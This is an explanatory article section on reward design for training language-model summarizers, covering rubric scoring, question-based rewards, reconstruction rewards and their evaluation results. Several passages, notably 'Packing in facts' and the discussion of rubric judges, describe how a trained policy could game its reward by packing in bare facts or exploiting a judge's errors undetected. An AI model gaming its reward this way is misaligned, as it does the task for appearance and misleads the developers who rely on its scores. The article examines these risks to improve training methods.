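Developers can also write a *rubric* for each document, a list of specific things a good response should do. *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (2026) trains models this way. GPT-5.4 Mini checks the response against every item, and items count for 1.0, 0.6 or 0.3 depending on their importance. Other items describe mistakes, which lower the reward, but never below zero.

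For a summary of the mill novel, a rubric might give 1.0 for saying that Tomas burned down the mill, 0.6 for the resentment between the sisters, and 0.3 each for the burned letter and Ruth's departure. A summary that mentioned everything except the resentment would earn 1.6 of 2.2 points, or 0.73. The rubric could also subtract points for saying that Ruth started the fire. Unlike the average of a summary's claim scores, this reward falls when the summary leaves out something important. Extra true sentences earn nothing unless the rubric covers them.

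Rubrics can also discourage long answers. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a small test on following complex instructions, in which training on rubric scores raised the average score on separate prompts from 0.756 to 0.795, while responses became a third shorter. The team also used those prompts to choose which version of the model to keep, so the gain may be slightly exaggerated.

Writing the rubric is the hard part. Someone who has read the novel can include the resentment and the clock. A model that writes the rubric from a summary, or from one chapter at a time, may leave out both, and training would then teach the policy that neither matters. The judge's mistakes also become part of the reward. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the two kinds of judge made many of the same errors, so testing the policy with a different judge after training may not reveal that it has learned to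 exploit the first one.

### Whether a summary helps someone answer questions

As described earlier, Jeong and colleagues reward a running summary for making the right answers to later questions more probable. For scientific papers, the summary can have at most 500 tokens, and so can each new piece of text. The reward for usefulness is an average over the n tokens of the correct answers:

r(useful) = (1/n) Σ [ log q(answer token | summary) − log q(answer token | no summary) ]

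Here q is the probability that Jeong's critic model gives. Subtracting the second term removes credit for questions the critic could answer without a summary.

A second reward discourages inventions. For a summary of m tokens, it is

r(grounded) = (1/m) Σ [ log q(summary token | input) − log q(summary token | no input) ]

where the input is the previous summary and the new piece of text. Suppose the paper reports 240 patients. If the critic gives "240" a probability of 0.5 with the input and 0.01 without it, the token contributes log 50, or about 3.9. If the summary says "310" and the probability is 0.01 either way, it contributes nothing. The team rescales both rewards so that a summary of ordinary quality earns about zero, which avoids rewarding a model just for taking more steps.

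At the end, another model answers five multiple-choice questions from the summary alone. It scores 1 for a right answer, −1/3 for a wrong one and 0 for answering that the summary doesn't contain enough information, so guessing gains nothing on average. GPT-4.1 also counted how many of each summary's claims the paper supported, and judged whether the summary was more useful than one from the untrained model.

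| Training | Score on questions (%) | Supported claims | Judged more useful than untrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 33.0 | – |
| Reward for the final questions only | 54.4 | 47.3 | 62.5 |
| Rewards at each step only | 50.3 | 63.4 | 47.0 |
| Both | 66.4 | 54.0 | 72.9 |

The combination did best on the questions. Its lead was larger for technical details that appeared only near the beginning of a paper; on these, it scored 48.6%, against 32.2% for training on the final questions alone. The rewards at each step evidently helped the model retain material it would not need until much later.

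### Packing in facts

The third row of the table shows how a policy could game such a reward. Without the final questions, the model's summaries contained more supported claims than those in any other row, but GPT-4.1 preferred them to the untrained model's less than half the time.

If a bare fact takes 15 tokens and a fact with its explanation takes 25, a 500-token summary has room for 33 bare facts or 20 explained ones. An examiner who asks about facts at random will give the summary of bare facts a higher score, though most people would rather read the explanations. The final questions partly corrected this bias toward bare facts because they required the reader to combine information from different sections.

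A summary's score on questions also doesn't fully measure its usefulness. Summaries from MemAgent, an earlier method, beat the untrained model's on usefulness 80.1% of the time, but scored only 52.9% on the questions. GPT-4.1 preferred Jeong's method to MemAgent in a direct comparison, so the ranking depends on how the methods are compared.

In a second test, the model kept notes on a user during a conversation. When it was trained only on the accuracy of the final notes, those notes were rated 8.79 out of 10 for accuracy, close to the full method's 9.00. But an assistant that relied on the model's notes during the conversation got lower satisfaction ratings than one with no notes. The reward was based only on the final version, so it didn't penalize errors in earlier versions that had already misled the assistant.

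### Rebuilding the source from its summary

Question-based rewards need someone to write the questions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SumOne*, avoid this by testing how well a summary helps a model rebuild the original. They train a small summariser for the histories of AI agents, such as records of web searches and code changes. The software divides a history into blocks of about 512 tokens and hides half of them at random. A second model sees the summary and the remaining blocks, and tries to restore what is missing. A third model scores each restored block for recall, the share of the original content that it recovers, and precision, the share of its own content that is correct. The reward is

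R = average of (recall + precision) − λ · (summary length / maximum length)

If recall is 0.6, precision is 0.8, λ is 0.5 and the summary uses 40% of the maximum length, the reward is 0.6 + 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.2. If the maximum is 2,000 tokens, another 40-token sentence increases the length penalty by 0.01, so it raises the reward only if it improves the reconstruction's combined recall and precision by more than 0.01.

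The results show each agent's success rate with different kinds of memory, or its F1 score in the case of web research:

| Memory | Web research | Fixing software |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Summaries by the agent itself | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Summaries by the small model before training | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| Summaries by the small model after training | 0.48 | 0.59 |

The trained summariser kept most of the benefit of the full history, and web research cost 22% as much as with the full history. This is good evidence that a model can learn from reconstruction to keep what an agent needs later, without anyone specifying the task.

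A novel is different because its passages are not equally important. The formula gives every hidden block the same weight, so a description of the weather counts as much as Tomas's confession. The formula may also undervalue themes. If forty passages show Ruth and Ines slighting each other and half are hidden, the second model could infer their resentment from the other twenty. A summary would then gain little by stating the resentment, and more by including a surprising detail that appears only once.

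Another risk is that the summary includes invented statements. Jeong and colleagues rejected a reconstruction reward because adding a false sentence to a set of true ones may not make the source harder to rebuild. The precision score in *SumOne* catches a false statement if it ends up in a restored block. If the second model ignores the statement, the only penalty is for the length it adds to the summary.

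### Questions from a single passage

Any reward based on questions or blocks can have the same limits as judging one passage at a time. If a developer writes one question for each of a novel's 200 passages, "Where was the letter?" will probably be among them, but "Why did the sisters fall out?" may not be. A policy trained on those questions would learn to include the letter's location and leave out the reason for the sisters' quarrel, though most readers want the opposite.

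*SumOne* offers a hint that this happens. On a test of memory for long conversations, training raised the small model's score on questions about a single conversation from 0.38 to 0.48, but its score on questions that combined several conversations fell from 0.51 to 0.41. We would expect this from a reward that checks separate blocks. But even with the full history, the score on the combined questions was only 0.50, so that part of the test may not be very reliable.

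Jeong and colleagues write questions that span sections of a paper. *BookAsSumQA* also looks beyond single passages, but it uses its questions to test summaries, not to train the models that write them. A model reads a book in pieces of 1,200 characters and notes relationships between characters, events and ideas, scoring each from 1 to 10 for its importance in that piece. If a relationship comes up again, its scores are added together, and only relationships with a total of at least 10 can become questions.

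This would work well for the sisters' resentment. Forty slights that scored 2 each would total 80, even though no single passage made the theme look important. It would still fail for the clock, because two passing mentions that scored 1 each would total only 2. A reader has to understand how the novel ends to know that those mentions matter. The project has not yet compared its scores with human judgments.

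### What readers of the source found

This newer work relied mostly on models for evaluation. The usefulness of Jeong's summaries was judged using GPT-4.1. Zhang, Yang and colleagues had people rate 600 summaries from their dataset, which averaged 4.7 out of 5, but these were reference summaries written by Gemini, not the trained model's output.

Song and colleagues' test is still the best evidence from people who could check the source. Faithfulness and coverage both improved in that test, which suggests that a wider set of checks can produce better summaries for readers, but the documents were a small fraction of the length of a novel.

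A similar test for novels need not be very expensive. Kim and colleagues paid $5,200 for readers to judge five summaries of each of 26 books. The same amount could pay readers to judge summaries from before and after training with several of these rewards. They could say whether the extra questions answered, rubric items met or blocks restored had made the summary a better account of the book.
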